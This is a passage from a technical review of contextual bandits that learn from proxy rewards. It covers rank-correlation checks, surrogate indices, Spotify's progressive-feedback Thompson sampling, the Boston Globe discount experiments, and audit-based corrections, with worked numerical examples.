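Lee and colleagues conclude that only the arm-level test catches the problem. But the arm-level correlation was also positive at γ = 2, even though the policy already did worse than the best fixed arm, so a positive correlation is weak evidence that the proxy is sound.

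A rank correlation depends on the order of all the arms, but a bandit ends up playing only the arm the proxy ranks highest. With five arms, a proxy can have a correlation of exactly zero if it picks the best arm and reverses the other four, or if it picks the worst arm and orders the other four correctly. With twenty arms, a proxy can pick the worst arm and still have a rank correlation of +0.71. The operator should therefore also subtract the target mean of the proxy-best arm from the highest target mean. The difference estimates D_p, the loss per round once the algorithm has learned the proxy. For the news service, the estimate from the log is 0.06.

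For a contextual bandit, this comparison has to cover each large group of users separately. In the earlier example of accidental taps on phones, the overall correlation would have been perfect, but a contextual bandit would have shown phone users the worse layout.

### Errors that the two averages share

A proxy can look better than it is when its mean and the true outcome's mean are estimated from the same users. Suppose a firm tests five identical messages. By chance, one group contains keener users, who click more and buy more, so its message seems better on both measures. Across the five messages, mean clicks and mean purchases will tend to show the same correlation as clicks and purchases do across individual users, even though the messages all have the same effect.

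Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, analysed this problem for Netflix, which chooses proxies by comparing their effects with the target's across past experiments. For experiments that divide n users equally between two arms, the expected covariance of the estimated effects is

covariance of the true effects + 4Ω/n,

where Ω is the average covariance between proxy and target among users in the same arm. Adding experiments does not shrink the second term, but adding users to each one does. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that a naive comparison can therefore prefer a proxy whose link to the target comes mostly from noise.

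The simplest remedy is to divide each arm's users into two random halves, then estimate the proxy mean from one half and the target mean from the other. The errors in the two estimates are then independent, but each estimate is less precise.

Evidence suggests that the shared error can help an operator choose among many proxies. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) compared 69 candidate proxies across 262 experiments at the retailer Zalando. Candidates with more shared error also tended to agree better with the target on separate halves of the customers, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations calibrated to these data, the uncorrected method ordered two candidates correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the most aggressive correction.

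Provenzano explains the result with two candidates whose true covariances with the target are 1.0 and 0.8. Shared errors add 1.0 and 0.4 to these, so the observed gap is 0.8. Subtracting the shared error correctly reduces the gap to 0.2 but leaves the random noise as large as before, so the corrected ranking takes sixteen times as many experiments to be as reliable as the uncorrected one.

This works only if proxies that track the target across users also track it across treatments. Clickbait is an exception because it raises clicks and lowers conversions, even when users who click more also convert more. An operator who wants to know whether a particular proxy moves opposite to the target should still use separate halves. In Provenzano's results, for example, measuring each decision and its payoff on the same customers raised the uncorrected method's apparent reward from 0.249 to 0.562.

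### The Thumbtack deployment

Lee and colleagues found an apparent surrogate paradox that arose in practice rather than in a constructed example. A push-notification system chose among about five messages, using a same-day signal as a proxy for conversion within 30 days. The signal correlated with conversion across users, but across messages the correlation was about −0.8. It became positive when the signal was measured over a longer window.

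With only five arms, this evidence is suggestive. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 give a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would produce such a correlation about 7 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues report a wide confidence interval and call the result directional.

After fixing their analysis, Lee and colleagues launched a new test with five messages and the reward that the protocol had selected. The system assigned messages at random to 10 per cent of users. In this group, a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days. In one segment of users, the trained policy beat random assignment by 43 per cent, but they label this an exploratory subgroup finding.

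The overall business result was null. The paper attributes this to the messages, which performed almost identically in the segment that produced most conversions. This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the apparent confirmation, because the 25-day ranking of nearly tied messages is mostly noise. The deployment did not randomly assign users to bandits with different rewards, which would have directly tested whether the protocol's choice of reward improves conversion. It shows how an operator can apply the checks, but not that applying them improves the target metric.

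This system used LinUCB, but the arm comparison also applies to Thompson sampling because it uses only the logged arms' mean proxy rewards and target outcomes. Both algorithms settle on the proxy-best arm if their models can represent the proxy means, so a reversed proxy leads them to the same wrong arm. If the model is misspecified, either algorithm may settle on a different arm, which the comparison would not predict.

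### Whether the proxy carries enough signal

An algorithm can learn too slowly from a proxy even when the proxy ranks the arms correctly. Lee and colleagues measure learning speed by replaying the random log in time order. At each event, the algorithm chooses an arm. If its choice matches the logged arm, it receives the recorded reward and updates; otherwise, the replay skips the event. With K arms, only about one event in K is usable.

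One simulation compared two proxies with the same best arms, one available on every event and the other on 10 per cent of events. Training on the whole log at once led to the best policy with either proxy. In the replay, the policy that learned from the denser proxy was ahead by 50 percentage points early on. On the covertype data, the denser reward also produced a better policy at every horizon.

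These learning curves are for LinUCB. An operator who plans to use Thompson sampling should replay the log with that algorithm, and do so several times because its draws are random. Sparse rewards should slow Thompson sampling too, because its posterior narrows only when a reward arrives. A signal on one event in ten takes about ten times as many rounds to provide the same evidence as a signal on every event. Among aligned proxies, Lee and colleagues recommend the densest. In the follow-up deployment, adding a measure of user sessions to the reward roughly tripled the share of users who gave a non-zero signal, without changing which policy the bandit learned.

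A test of whether the average reward differs between arms can miss differences that depend on the user. In one simulation, each of five user groups had a different best arm, with a success rate of 0.40 for that arm and 0.15 for the others. Every arm had the same average of 0.20, so the test correctly found no difference (p = 0.75). A contextual bandit could double the success rate to 0.40 by matching arms to groups.

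Delay also limits what the algorithm can learn. In the simulations, when a proxy arrived 14 days late, the bandit had no information for the first 14 days and did not converge within 60 days. The operator must then wait for the test's target outcomes, and more traffic cannot shorten that wait.

### Reading an estimated lift

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. The simplest method, inverse propensity weighting, computes

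V = (1/n) · Σ_i [π(a_i | x_i) / p_i] · Y_i,

where Y_i is the outcome for user i, p_i is the probability with which the log assigned the arm a_i, and π(a_i | x_i) is the probability with which the new policy would choose that arm in context x_i. To evaluate always showing layout 1, the service gives a weight of 3 to each visitor who saw it and 0 to everyone else. With clicks as the outcome, the estimate is 0.30, or 20 per cent better than random choice. With retention it is 0.04, which is 45 per cent worse. Both estimates are correct, so the lift is meaningful only if the operator puts the target outcome in the formula.

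The weighted estimate is unbiased when the assignment probabilities are known, but it discards most of the log. The direct method uses the whole log to fit a model of the outcome, then averages the model's predictions for the arms that the new policy would choose. Doubly robust estimation, which Lee and colleagues prefer, starts from those predictions and adds a weighted correction for the model's errors on users whose logged arm matches the new policy's choice.

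The direct method often gives a narrow confidence interval because its predictions change little from one sample of users to another. But if the model has the wrong form, it makes much the same error in every sample. The interval measures only variation between samples, so it can be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the Open Bandit data, click logs from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN. They estimated the click rate of a Thompson sampling policy whose recorded rate was 0.00420. The direct method's 95 per cent interval, 0.00438 to 0.00474, excluded that rate. The weighting methods' intervals included it but were about twenty times as wide.

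The recorded rate of 0.00420 may be imprecise, because it rests on only about 42 clicks in 10,000 impressions. Its 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.0029 to 0.0055, which contains the direct method's whole interval. The covertype data give a firmer example, because the labels give the policy's true accuracy, 0.729, which lies outside the direct method's interval of 0.679 to 0.688.

The choice of baseline can also mislead. Lee and colleagues simulated five arms whose success rates did not depend on the user, so personalisation could not help. A contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6 per cent by avoiding the weaker arms. A fair baseline is the best fixed arm, but that arm may be hard to identify. In 31 per cent of the simulations, the arm that looked best in the training data was not the best in the evaluation data.

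### What a pass leaves open

Lee and colleagues treat their checks as necessary conditions that can justify a live test but not a full launch, and they set no numerical thresholds. A pass is even weaker evidence if the operator tried many proxies first. If an operator ranks five arms with 20 proxies that are unrelated to each other and to the target, the probability that at least one reaches a rank correlation of +0.8 with the target is about 75 per cent. An operator who selects a proxy this way needs a second random log to test it.

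A proxy that ranks today's arms correctly may also fail for new ones. Buyse and colleagues warn that a drug with a novel mechanism can affect survival in ways that earlier drugs did not, and that later changes in care can weaken a surrogate. Across ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time until the disease progressed explained 98 per cent of the variation in treatment effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after more follow-up treatments had become available, the figure was 46 per cent. For the news service, a test on three page layouts would provide little evidence about a fourth that changes how headlines are written.

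The log was also collected before publishers could respond to the bandit, and the relationship between clicks and retention may change for other reasons, so the operator has to repeat the arm comparison after launch. If the proxy fails before launch, the operator can use the log to build a better one, because the log pairs each visitor's early behaviour with a 60-day outcome.

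## Predicting the long-term outcome from early signals

For the news service, 60-day retention is the right reward, but it arrives too late to help with most visitors. Clicks arrive at once but favour the wrong layout. The service can also use signals that arrive during the 60 days, such as whether a visitor comes back the next day or has been away for a month, each of which makes the final outcome easier to predict. The algorithm can keep a posterior over each arm's mean target outcome and update it whenever a signal arrives. A simpler method combines the early signals into one predicted outcome and uses that as the reward.

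### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, gave this prediction its name. Let Y be the long-term outcome, S the early signals and X whatever the operator knows about the user beforehand. The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome, in historical data H, of users with the same signals and background:

index = E_H[Y | S, X].

The historical data must contain the early signals and the long-term outcome, but need not include the arms under study. A new experiment assigns the arms at random and records only the early signals. The index is the long-term outcome predicted from those signals, and its average for each arm serves as the estimate of that arm's average long-term outcome.

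Suppose 42 per cent of the news service's past visitors who returned within a week were still there after 60 days, compared with 2 per cent of those who didn't return. The index is 0.42 for a visitor who returns in the first week and 0.02 for anyone else. If 5, 20 and 15 per cent of visitors return under layouts 1, 2 and 3, the average index for layout 2 is 0.20 · 0.42 + 0.80 · 0.02 = 0.10. The averages for layouts 1 and 3 are 0.04 and 0.08. All three averages equal the actual retention rates, so the service could rank the layouts after a week.

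Predicting the long-term outcome from early signals works only if the arm affects that outcome only through the signals, as Prentice required of a single proxy. This condition is more plausible for a rich set of signals than for a single one, because an arm can affect the outcome in several ways. The relationship between the signals and the outcome must also be the same in the historical data as in the new experiment.

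When these conditions hold, the index saves time and can also give more precise estimates than the outcome it replaces. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training experiment in California and found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on mean employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) explains that the index discards variation in the long-term outcome that is unrelated to the treatment.

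The next table adds two invented layouts for which the conditions fail.

| Layout | Return within a week | Average index | Actual retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4: sends daily reminders for a week | 40% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 5: starts asking for payment in week three | 25% | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Reminders bring back many visitors who have little interest in the news, so only 15 per cent of layout 4's returning visitors stay, instead of 42 per cent. Yang and colleagues describe a similar risk at a newspaper, where an offer might lead casual subscribers to read sections that only the most dedicated subscribers used to read. Layout 5 drives visitors away after the first week, when the index can no longer change. An algorithm that learned from the index would prefer both layouts to layout 2.

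The condition can fail even if a layout affects retention only through first-week visits. Keen readers are more likely both to return and to stay, and reminders lower the share of keen readers among those who return. Yang and colleagues warn that such hidden traits also make it harder to test the condition by checking whether the arm still predicts the outcome among users with the same signals.

To choose an arm, the operator only needs to rank the arms correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that an index leads to the best policy if, for every type of user, it ranks the arms in the same order as their long-term outcomes. An operator can therefore test an index on a random log like any other proxy. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) develops a version for medicine that treats the estimated index as a single candidate surrogate and evaluates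 it across past trials.

### Thompson sampling on an index at *The Boston Globe*

Yang and colleagues used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. Their first experiment covered about 45,000 subscribers, of whom 806 paid $4.99 a week for eight weeks instead of the usual $6.93 a week. The early signals were six months of revenue and the number of articles each subscriber read in the site's 20 most visited sections. A model trained on earlier subscribers used these signals to predict revenue over 18 months or three years.

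A second experiment, with about 95,000 subscribers, used a bootstrap form of Thompson sampling. The researchers resampled the data from the first experiment many times and estimated the best policy from each resample. A subscriber's chance of receiving an offer was the share of resamples whose policy recommended one. The variation between resamples replaces a posterior, which is useful when the model is too complex to apply Bayes' rule in practice. Five of the six offers in this experiment were new, so the researchers used the algorithm only to choose who got an offer and picked the offer itself uniformly at random.

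Eighteen months after the first experiment began, Yang and colleagues compared policies by actual revenue. A policy learned from the six-month index earned $8 less per subscriber than one learned from the true 18-month outcomes, with a 95 per cent interval from $24 less to $5 more. Policies that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount. Policies learned from the index did, except when the index used only one month of signals. The discount lasted eight weeks, so a one-month index contained no information about how subscribers reacted when the price rose again.

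This comparison supports the index more than it supports Thompson sampling, because the experiment did not include another way of exploring. The $4–5 million the paper reports for both experiments is also three-year revenue projected from the index. Resampling accounts for chance variation in the data, but the method still treats the index as if it were the outcome.

### How Impatient Bandits works

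Spotify's method keeps the remaining uncertainty in the posterior. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies how to recommend newly released podcasts, for which the service has no long-term record. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) introduced the algorithm in a conference paper with the same main title.

The reward is the number of days on which a user listens to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it. For each user, the system records a vector Y = (Y_1, ..., Y_60), adding one entry each day, where Y_j is 1 if the user listened on day j and 0 otherwise. The reward is the sum of the entries. Each podcast a has an unknown vector θ_a, which contains the average of each entry over all potential listeners.

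1. **Fit the prior.** From past podcasts, the operator estimates the average daily listening pattern m, a covariance matrix Σ that describes how podcasts differ from one another, and a noise matrix V that describes how listeners to the same podcast differ. A new podcast's θ_a starts with a normal distribution with mean m and covariance Σ.
2. **Update on partial records.** Each day the algorithm updates its distribution for θ_a on every entry that has arrived, including entries from users whose 60 days have only begun.
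3. **Draw.** For the next user, it draws one complete 60-day vector for each podcast from that podcast's posterior.
4. **Choose.** It adds up the entries of each vector and recommends the podcast with the highest total.

In the update, suppose the algorithm has seen the first ℓ entries of one user's record, and call them y. Write m_ℓ for the first ℓ entries of m, Σ_ℓ and V_ℓ for the parts of the two matrices that cover those days, and C for the covariance of all 60 days with those ℓ days. Then

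G = C · (Σ_ℓ + V_ℓ)^(−1),

new m = m + G · (y − m_ℓ),

new Σ = Σ − G · C^T.

The matrix C lets the algorithm use early days to predict later ones. If past podcasts with many listeners on day 3 also tended to have many on day 40, a high count on day 3 raises the estimate for day 40. One user's activity is also correlated across days, so the algorithm must not treat each new day as evidence from a new person. Zhang and colleagues handle this by removing from each entry the part that the user's earlier days already predict.

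A normal distribution describes a single 0 or 1 poorly. McDonald and colleagues argue that this matters little because the algorithm estimates averages over many listeners, which are approximately normal.

### One update with two signals

The news service can do the same calculation by hand if it uses only two signals, the first-week return rate and the 60-day retention rate. Suppose that across past layouts the first-week rate averaged 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 60-day rate averaged 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the correlation between them was 0.8. The service shows a new layout to 400 visitors, and 80 of them return in the first week, a rate of 0.20.

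The covariance between the two rates is 0.8 · 0.05 · 0.02 = 0.0008. The variance of the return rate across layouts is 0.0025, and sampling 400 visitors adds noise with a variance of 0.15 · 0.85/400 ≈ 0.0003. Each point the observed return rate is above the prior mean therefore raises expected retention by 0.0008/0.0028 ≈ 0.28 points. The new mean for retention is 0.08 + 0.28 · 0.05 ≈ 0.094.

After 60 days, 28 of the same visitors, or 7 per cent, still use the service. The second update combines both signals and allows for the correlation between them within a layout, which is about 0.53 if 42 per cent of returning visitors and 2 per cent of the others stay. The last column compares the new layout with layout 2, whose retention rate the service already knows to be 0.10.

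| Data on the new layout | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that a draw exceeds 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.020 | 16% |
| First-week returns of 400 visitors | 0.094 | 0.013 | 33% |
| Their 60-day retention as well | 0.081 | 0.010 | 3% |

The early signal doubles the new layout's share of visitors, and the complete outcomes then reduce that share almost to zero. Even with unlimited visitors, first-week returns alone would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.02 · √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.012, because past layouts with the same return rate differed in retention.

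This exploration is useful, unlike exploration under a bias that the algorithm can never observe, because the algorithm eventually observes every visitor's retention, which resolves the uncertainty.

### The regret bound

The bound of Zhang and colleagues applies to each day separately, because their aim is to choose well before any reward is complete. For K arms, the expected regret per user on day t is at most

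e^(−VoPF(t)) · σ · √(2K · ln K / (σ²/τ² + n)) + rounding error.

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual rewards around an arm's mean, τ is the prior standard deviation of that mean, and n is the number of users whose outcomes are complete. The rounding error arises because the proof covers a version that gives each arm a fixed share of the day's users rather than drawing separately for each user. The reward in this theorem is the 60-day outcome, so the bound limits regret in that outcome, not in an early signal.

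VoPF stands for the value of progressive feedback. It is the information that incomplete records add about an arm's mean reward, beyond what complete records already provide, if every earlier user had been shown that arm. In the normal model it equals

VoPF(t) = ½ · ln(variance without the early signals / variance with them).

The factor e^(−VoPF(t)) is therefore a ratio of standard deviations. In the worked example it is 0.013/0.020, or about 0.66, so the first-week returns of 400 visitors reduce the bound by about a third before any 60-day outcome is known. If the early signals don't help predict the outcome, the factor is 1 and the bound is the ordinary one for delayed rewards. An operator can estimate VoPF from historical data and use it to compare possible signals before launch.

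VoPF describes information that the algorithm could have collected, but Thompson sampling collects little about the arms it rarely plays. The proof deals with this in three steps.

1. Expected regret is at most √(2 · ln K · U), where U is the average over arms of the posterior variance of each arm's mean reward, weighted by the probability that the arm is best.
2. The algorithm plays each arm with the probability that it is best. An arm with few plays may have a large variance, but it also gets little weight in U.
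3. Weighting each observation by the inverse of the probability of playing its arm then shows that U is at most about K times the variance that would remain if every user had seen the arm.

The bound is more useful for comparing signals than for predicting losses. With three layouts and the prior from the worked example, it allows a loss of about 0.034 retained visitors per round after those first-week returns, about twice the average loss of about 0.017 from choosing at random. In simulations with 20 arms and 25 daily outcomes, however, the benefit of early signals closely followed VoPF over time. Zhang and colleagues measured this benefit as the logarithm of the ratio between the regret of an algorithm that waited for complete rewards and the regret of their own algorithm.

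### Experiments on podcast data

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used 8.77 million listening records from Spotify. They fitted the prior to 200 podcasts released between September and December 2021, then ran the algorithms on 200 others from January to March 2022. Each simulated recommendation drew a random listener's record for the chosen podcast. All four versions in the table used Thompson sampling.

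| Version | What it learns from | Regret with 200 podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | All 60 days, immediately | Lowest |
| Progressive (the full method) | Each day as it arrives | Slightly above the oracle |
| Delayed | Complete 60-day records only | High for 60 days, then improves |
| Day-two proxy | Whether the user listens on day 2 | Keeps growing at a steady rate |

Regret appeared to grow more slowly than the number of rounds for every version except the day-two proxy. McDonald and colleagues found that this proxy performed about as well as the full method for the first month, so a four-week trial would have shown little wrong with it. After that, its loss per recommendation stopped falling. It had settled quickly on a few inferior podcasts.

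The full method did well because early listening predicts later listening. McDonald and colleagues estimate that eight days of data from a very large number of users explain half of the variance in podcasts' mean rewards, and that a month of data explains 95 per cent.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted prior with an uninformative one, regret rose to about the level of the delayed version. The new prior treated the 60 days as unrelated, so a good first week no longer raised the estimate for the second month. The replacement also changed the prior mean and the noise matrix, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the correlations.

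Waiting for complete rewards works even worse when the arms keep changing. In another simulation, 60 podcasts were available at a time and a new one replaced the oldest each day, so each podcast left the catalogue about when its first complete record arrived. The delayed version did no better than the day-two proxy over 340 days, and the full method had less than half the regret of either.

These simulations replay the behaviour of people who had found each podcast in the ordinary way. Listeners who try a podcast because an algorithm recommended it may behave differently, and only a live test can show whether they do.

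### The live test at Spotify

Spotify ran a two-month A/B test on a home-page shelf that recommends podcasts the user has never played. According to Zhang and colleagues, the test involved hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked podcasts by the same score: the probability that a user who sees the recommendation starts listening, multiplied by the number of days, out of 60, that the user is then expected to listen.

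The versions differed only in how they estimated the number of days. The control used records at least 60 days old and gave newer podcasts a standard value. The treatment used the Bayesian update on partial records. The table shows the change in the treatment group relative to the control group.

| Measure | Recent podcasts | All podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations seen | +2.15% | −0.02% |
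| First listens per recommendation | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Days of listening per recommendation, over 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening per recommendation, over 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

The treatment recommended recent podcasts about as often as the control did, but it chose different ones. Zhang and colleagues later ranked these podcasts by how much their listeners had come back, and found that the treatment had shifted recommendations from the lower half of the ranking to the top. Across the whole shelf, first listens fell slightly while long-term listening rose, so a team that judged the test by first listens would have rejected the better system.

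This is strong evidence for the Bayesian update but not for Thompson sampling, because neither version explored on purpose. Both ranked podcasts by a fixed score, and the treatment used the posterior mean instead of a random draw. The measures also count only listening that began with a recommendation on the shelf, so an hour that a user moved from one podcast to another appears as a gain. Spotify ran further tests in other parts of the app and then adopted the method for all its users.

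### Arms unlike the past

The prior assumes that new arms resemble past ones. A podcast that tells one story in ten daily episodes could have an excellent first week and no listeners in the second month. Zhang and colleagues allow a separate prior for each category, which would help if such series had their own category. But McDonald and colleagues found that podcasts differ much more within categories than between them. The regret bound assumes a correct prior, and Zhang and colleagues give no conditions under which historical data will produce one.

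Early signals can make a layout look better than it is, as with layout 4, which sends reminders. Suppose the news service uses the prior from the worked example and 400 of the first 1,000 visitors return within a week. The posterior for retention then has a mean of 0.156 and a standard deviation of 0.0125, although the true rate is 0.072. Until the 60-day outcomes arrive, the algorithm shows layout 4 to almost everyone, and layout 4 retains 28 fewer visitors per 1,000 than layout 2.

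The algorithm's posterior is narrow even though a return rate of 40 per cent is five standard deviations above the prior mean. In a normal model with fixed covariances, the width of the posterior depends on the amount of data, not on how surprising the data are. An operator has to add a separate check, such as a cap on the share of visitors for any arm whose early signals fall far outside the historical range.

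Complete outcomes correct the error, but slowly. After the 60-day results of those 1,000 visitors arrive, the posterior mean is still 0.093, because the model continues to treat the high return rate as evidence in the layout's favour. That is below layout 2's rate of 0.10, so the algorithm starts to move visitors back to layout 2. With a surrogate index as the reward, the algorithm would never make this correction unless the operator refitted the index.

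### Engagement and what users value

Sixty days of listening is a better target than a click, but it is still a proxy if the operator wants satisfied users. Spotify's designers hypothesize that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping users form listening habits. The live experiment did not test this hypothesis, because it measured only recommendations seen, first listens and later listening. At *The Boston Globe*, the target was revenue, which measures a subscriber's value to the newspaper.

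People may also stay with a service out of inertia. Yang and colleagues cite a field experiment in which a telecommunications company contacted customers to recommend better-suited plans, and more of them left as a result. The experimenters argued that the contact made customers think about their past usage and weakened their habit of staying. If they are right, some customers had been staying without having recently considered whether they wanted the service.

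A layout with higher retention can therefore be less valuable to readers. Suppose the news service asks everyone who is still there after 60 days whether the time was well spent. Half of those who saw layout 2 say yes, compared with three quarters of those who saw layout 3. Layout 2 has the higher retention, 10 per cent against 8, but it produces 5 satisfied readers per 100 visitors, while layout 3 produces 6. An algorithm that accurately predicts retention from early signals would then settle on the less valuable layout sooner than one that waits for the 60-day results.

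The Spotify method can also optimize for a preference that users state in a survey. Its reward may be any fixed weighted sum of the recorded outcomes, so the operator can add the survey answer as the last entry of the outcome vector and give weight only to that entry. Returns and listening time would then serve as early evidence about the answer. To fit the prior, the operator needs survey answers for past arms, and these will be biased if satisfied users are more likely to reply.

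## Measuring the target outcome on a sample of rounds

A proxy or a prediction from early signals can rank a new arm wrongly even if it ranked earlier arms correctly. The operator can check for this by auditing some rounds, which means measuring their target outcomes directly. In a support centre, an audit is a human review of a transcript that a language model has already scored. Suppose the news service can learn whether a visitor stayed for 60 days only by contacting that visitor, which costs money. The service must then decide how many visitors to contact, which ones, and how to combine the results with the clicks it records for everyone.

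### Why proxy rewards alone are not enough

Ao and colleagues use two arms to prove the earlier theorem that proxy rewards alone cannot identify the best arm when the bias is unrestricted. Both arms' proxy rewards are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The arms differ only in the target outcome that goes with each proxy reward.

| | Target outcome when the proxy is 0 | Target outcome when the proxy is 1 | Mean |
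|---|---|---|---|
| Better arm | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Worse arm | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In world A the better arm is arm 1, and in world B it is arm 2. The proxy reward is a fair coin toss in both worlds, whichever arm a proxy-only procedure plays next, so every possible history has the same probability in both. This holds even if the procedure adapts its plays to earlier rewards and stops at a random time. The procedure therefore recommends arm 1 with the same probability q in both worlds. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in world A and q in world B, and at least one of these probabilities is one half or more.

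Thompson sampling on a proxy is such a procedure, because its posterior depends only on the proxy rewards. The proxy in this proof would look excellent in a test on individual users. Within each arm, the target outcome is exactly 0.8 higher when the proxy is 1, so the two are perfectly correlated. But the better arm also adds 0.2 to the target outcome on every play, which the proxy does not measure.

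The earlier idea of adding an unknown bias to the model meets the same limit. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examined this idea for language models that compare two answers at a time. The usual model gives each answer i a quality θ_i and a presentation feature x_i, such as 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. Apart from any preference for the answer shown first, the judge's choice between answers a and b depends on

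(θ_a + c · x_a) − (θ_b + c · x_b),

where c is the strength of the judge's bias. If c rises by some amount and the quality of every elaborate answer falls by the same amount, this difference doesn't change. The verdicts therefore can't separate quality from bias. On 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, Xu and colleagues found that every value of c fitted equally well, and that 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The estimate of c came entirely from the prior, which in effect assumed that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones.

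Correcting for bias this way helps when the assumption is roughly true, but when it is false the correction removes real quality along with the bias. In the tests, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaborateness reached a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setting. One remedy is to show the judge the same content in terse and elaborate forms, so that any preference between them must be bias. The news service has no equivalent, because a layout may change both clicks and retention. The other remedy is to check the correction against a small set of trusted labels, which here are the audits.

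### Why selected audits mislead

An operator who can run only a few audits may prefer to audit cases that look important, such as those with high scores. Averaging the results then gives the wrong mean, however many audits there are. An earlier version of Ao and colleagues' paper gives an example with two arms whose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Arm 1's target outcome equals its score, so its mean is 0.5. Arm 2's target outcome is 1 when the score is at most 0.5, and one minus the score otherwise, so its mean is 0.625.

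Suppose the operator audits every case with a score above 0.5 and 10 per cent of the others. The average audited outcome tends to 0.70 for arm 1 and 0.32 for arm 2. Arm 1 is the worse arm, but it appears far better because arm 2 does well on the cases that the operator seldom audits.

Inverse propensity weighting, introduced earlier for evaluating a new policy, also corrects this selection. Each audited low-scoring case gets a weight of 10 and each high-scoring case a weight of 1, so the two halves count equally again. For arm 2, the two halves average 1 and 0.25, which gives the correct mean of 0.625.

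### Correcting the proxy with audits

The same weights make it possible to combine audits with the proxy rewards from all plays. For play i of an arm, let F_i be the proxy reward, Y_i the target outcome and π_i the probability of an audit. Let A_i be 1 if the operator audits the play and 0 otherwise. The arm's target mean is its mean proxy reward plus the mean residual, where the residual is Y_i − F_i. Every play provides a proxy reward, but only audited plays provide a residual, so the estimate after n plays is

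μ̂_a = (1/n) · Σ_i [F_i + (A_i/π_i) · (Y_i − F_i)].

A play audited with probability 0.1 contributes ten times its residual if it is audited and nothing otherwise, so on average it contributes its residual. The estimate is therefore unbiased for a fixed number of plays, however large the proxy bias is and however it varies between arms.

When deciding whether to audit a play, the operator must record the audit probability, which can depend on anything already known about the play, including the proxy reward. Beyond that, the decision must not depend on the target outcome. Every play also needs some chance of an audit. If the service never contacts visitors on phones, the residual for those visitors remains unknown, and the impossibility theorem applies to them.

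### When the correction adds noise

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. If every play has the same audit probability π, the variance of the corrected estimate is

[Var(Y) + (1/π − 1) · E[(Y − F)²]] / n.

Suppose layout 1 has had 2,000 plays, the service audits a random 10 per cent of them, and every retained visitor clicked. The correlation between clicks and retention is then 0.31, the highest possible with a click rate of 30 per cent and a retention rate of 4 per cent. The residual is −1 for the 26 per cent of visitors who clicked but left, and 0 for everyone else. The variance is (0.0384 + 9 · 0.26)/2,000, so the standard error is about 0.034.

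Ignoring the clicks and averaging the 200 or so audited outcomes gives a standard error of √(0.0384/200), or about 0.014. The corrected estimate, which also uses 2,000 clicks, has a standard error of 0.034, about two and a half times as large. The service would have to audit about 43 per cent of the plays for the corrected estimate to be as precise as the simple average. Dividing the residuals by the actual number of audits instead of the expected number only lowers the corrected estimate's standard error to 0.030.

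The correction is noisy because it treats everyone who clicks as certain to stay, when only 13 per cent do. A better method replaces F_i in the formula with a fitted prediction, m_i = c + λ · F_i. The best coefficient λ is the covariance of the proxy and the target divided by the variance of the proxy, here 0.028/0.21 ≈ 0.13. The intercept c is zero because nobody stays without clicking. With this prediction, the standard error is about 0.013.

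The next table repeats the calculation for layout 2. There are again 2,000 plays, 10 per cent of them are audited at random, and every retained visitor clicked. The last column divides the retention gap of 0.06 by the standard error of the difference between the layouts.

| Estimate | Standard error, layout 1 | Standard error, layout 2 | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited outcomes alone | 0.014 | 0.021 | 2.4 |
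| Proxy with the full correction | 0.034 | 0.027 | 1.4 |
| Proxy with a fitted coefficient | 0.013 | 0.018 | 2.7 |

A weakly correlated proxy adds noise unless the operator scales it down, in which case it adds little information. As a rough rule, the unscaled correction gives a more precise estimate than the audited outcomes alone only if λ is above one half. Ao and colleagues show that the fitted version remains unbiased if the prediction uses only earlier audits and the operator sets it before deciding whether to audit the current play. A poor fit then only makes the estimate less precise.

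A good proxy reduces the cost of measuring the target outcome. Suppose human reviewers approve 60 per cent of a support script's calls, and a language model's yes-or-no verdict matches theirs in 90 per cent of calls. With 2,000 scored calls and 200 audits, even the unscaled correction has a standard error of 0.024, compared with 0.035 from the audits alone. At the earlier prices of $0.01 per score and $0.20 per audit, the scores and audits together cost $60. Reaching the same precision with audits alone would take about 420 audits and cost $84.

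### Choosing which rounds to audit

Uniform random auditing checks predictable cases as often as doubtful ones. For a fixed number of audits, the variance is lowest when each play's audit probability is proportional to the root-mean-square size of its residual. Ao and colleagues simulated two equally common kinds of case, one with five times the residual variance of the other. The ideal rule audits the noisier kind √5 ≈ 2.24 times as often, and it lowered total cost by 21.2 per cent compared with uniform auditing. A version that had to learn the variances from its own audits lowered it by 7.8 per cent.

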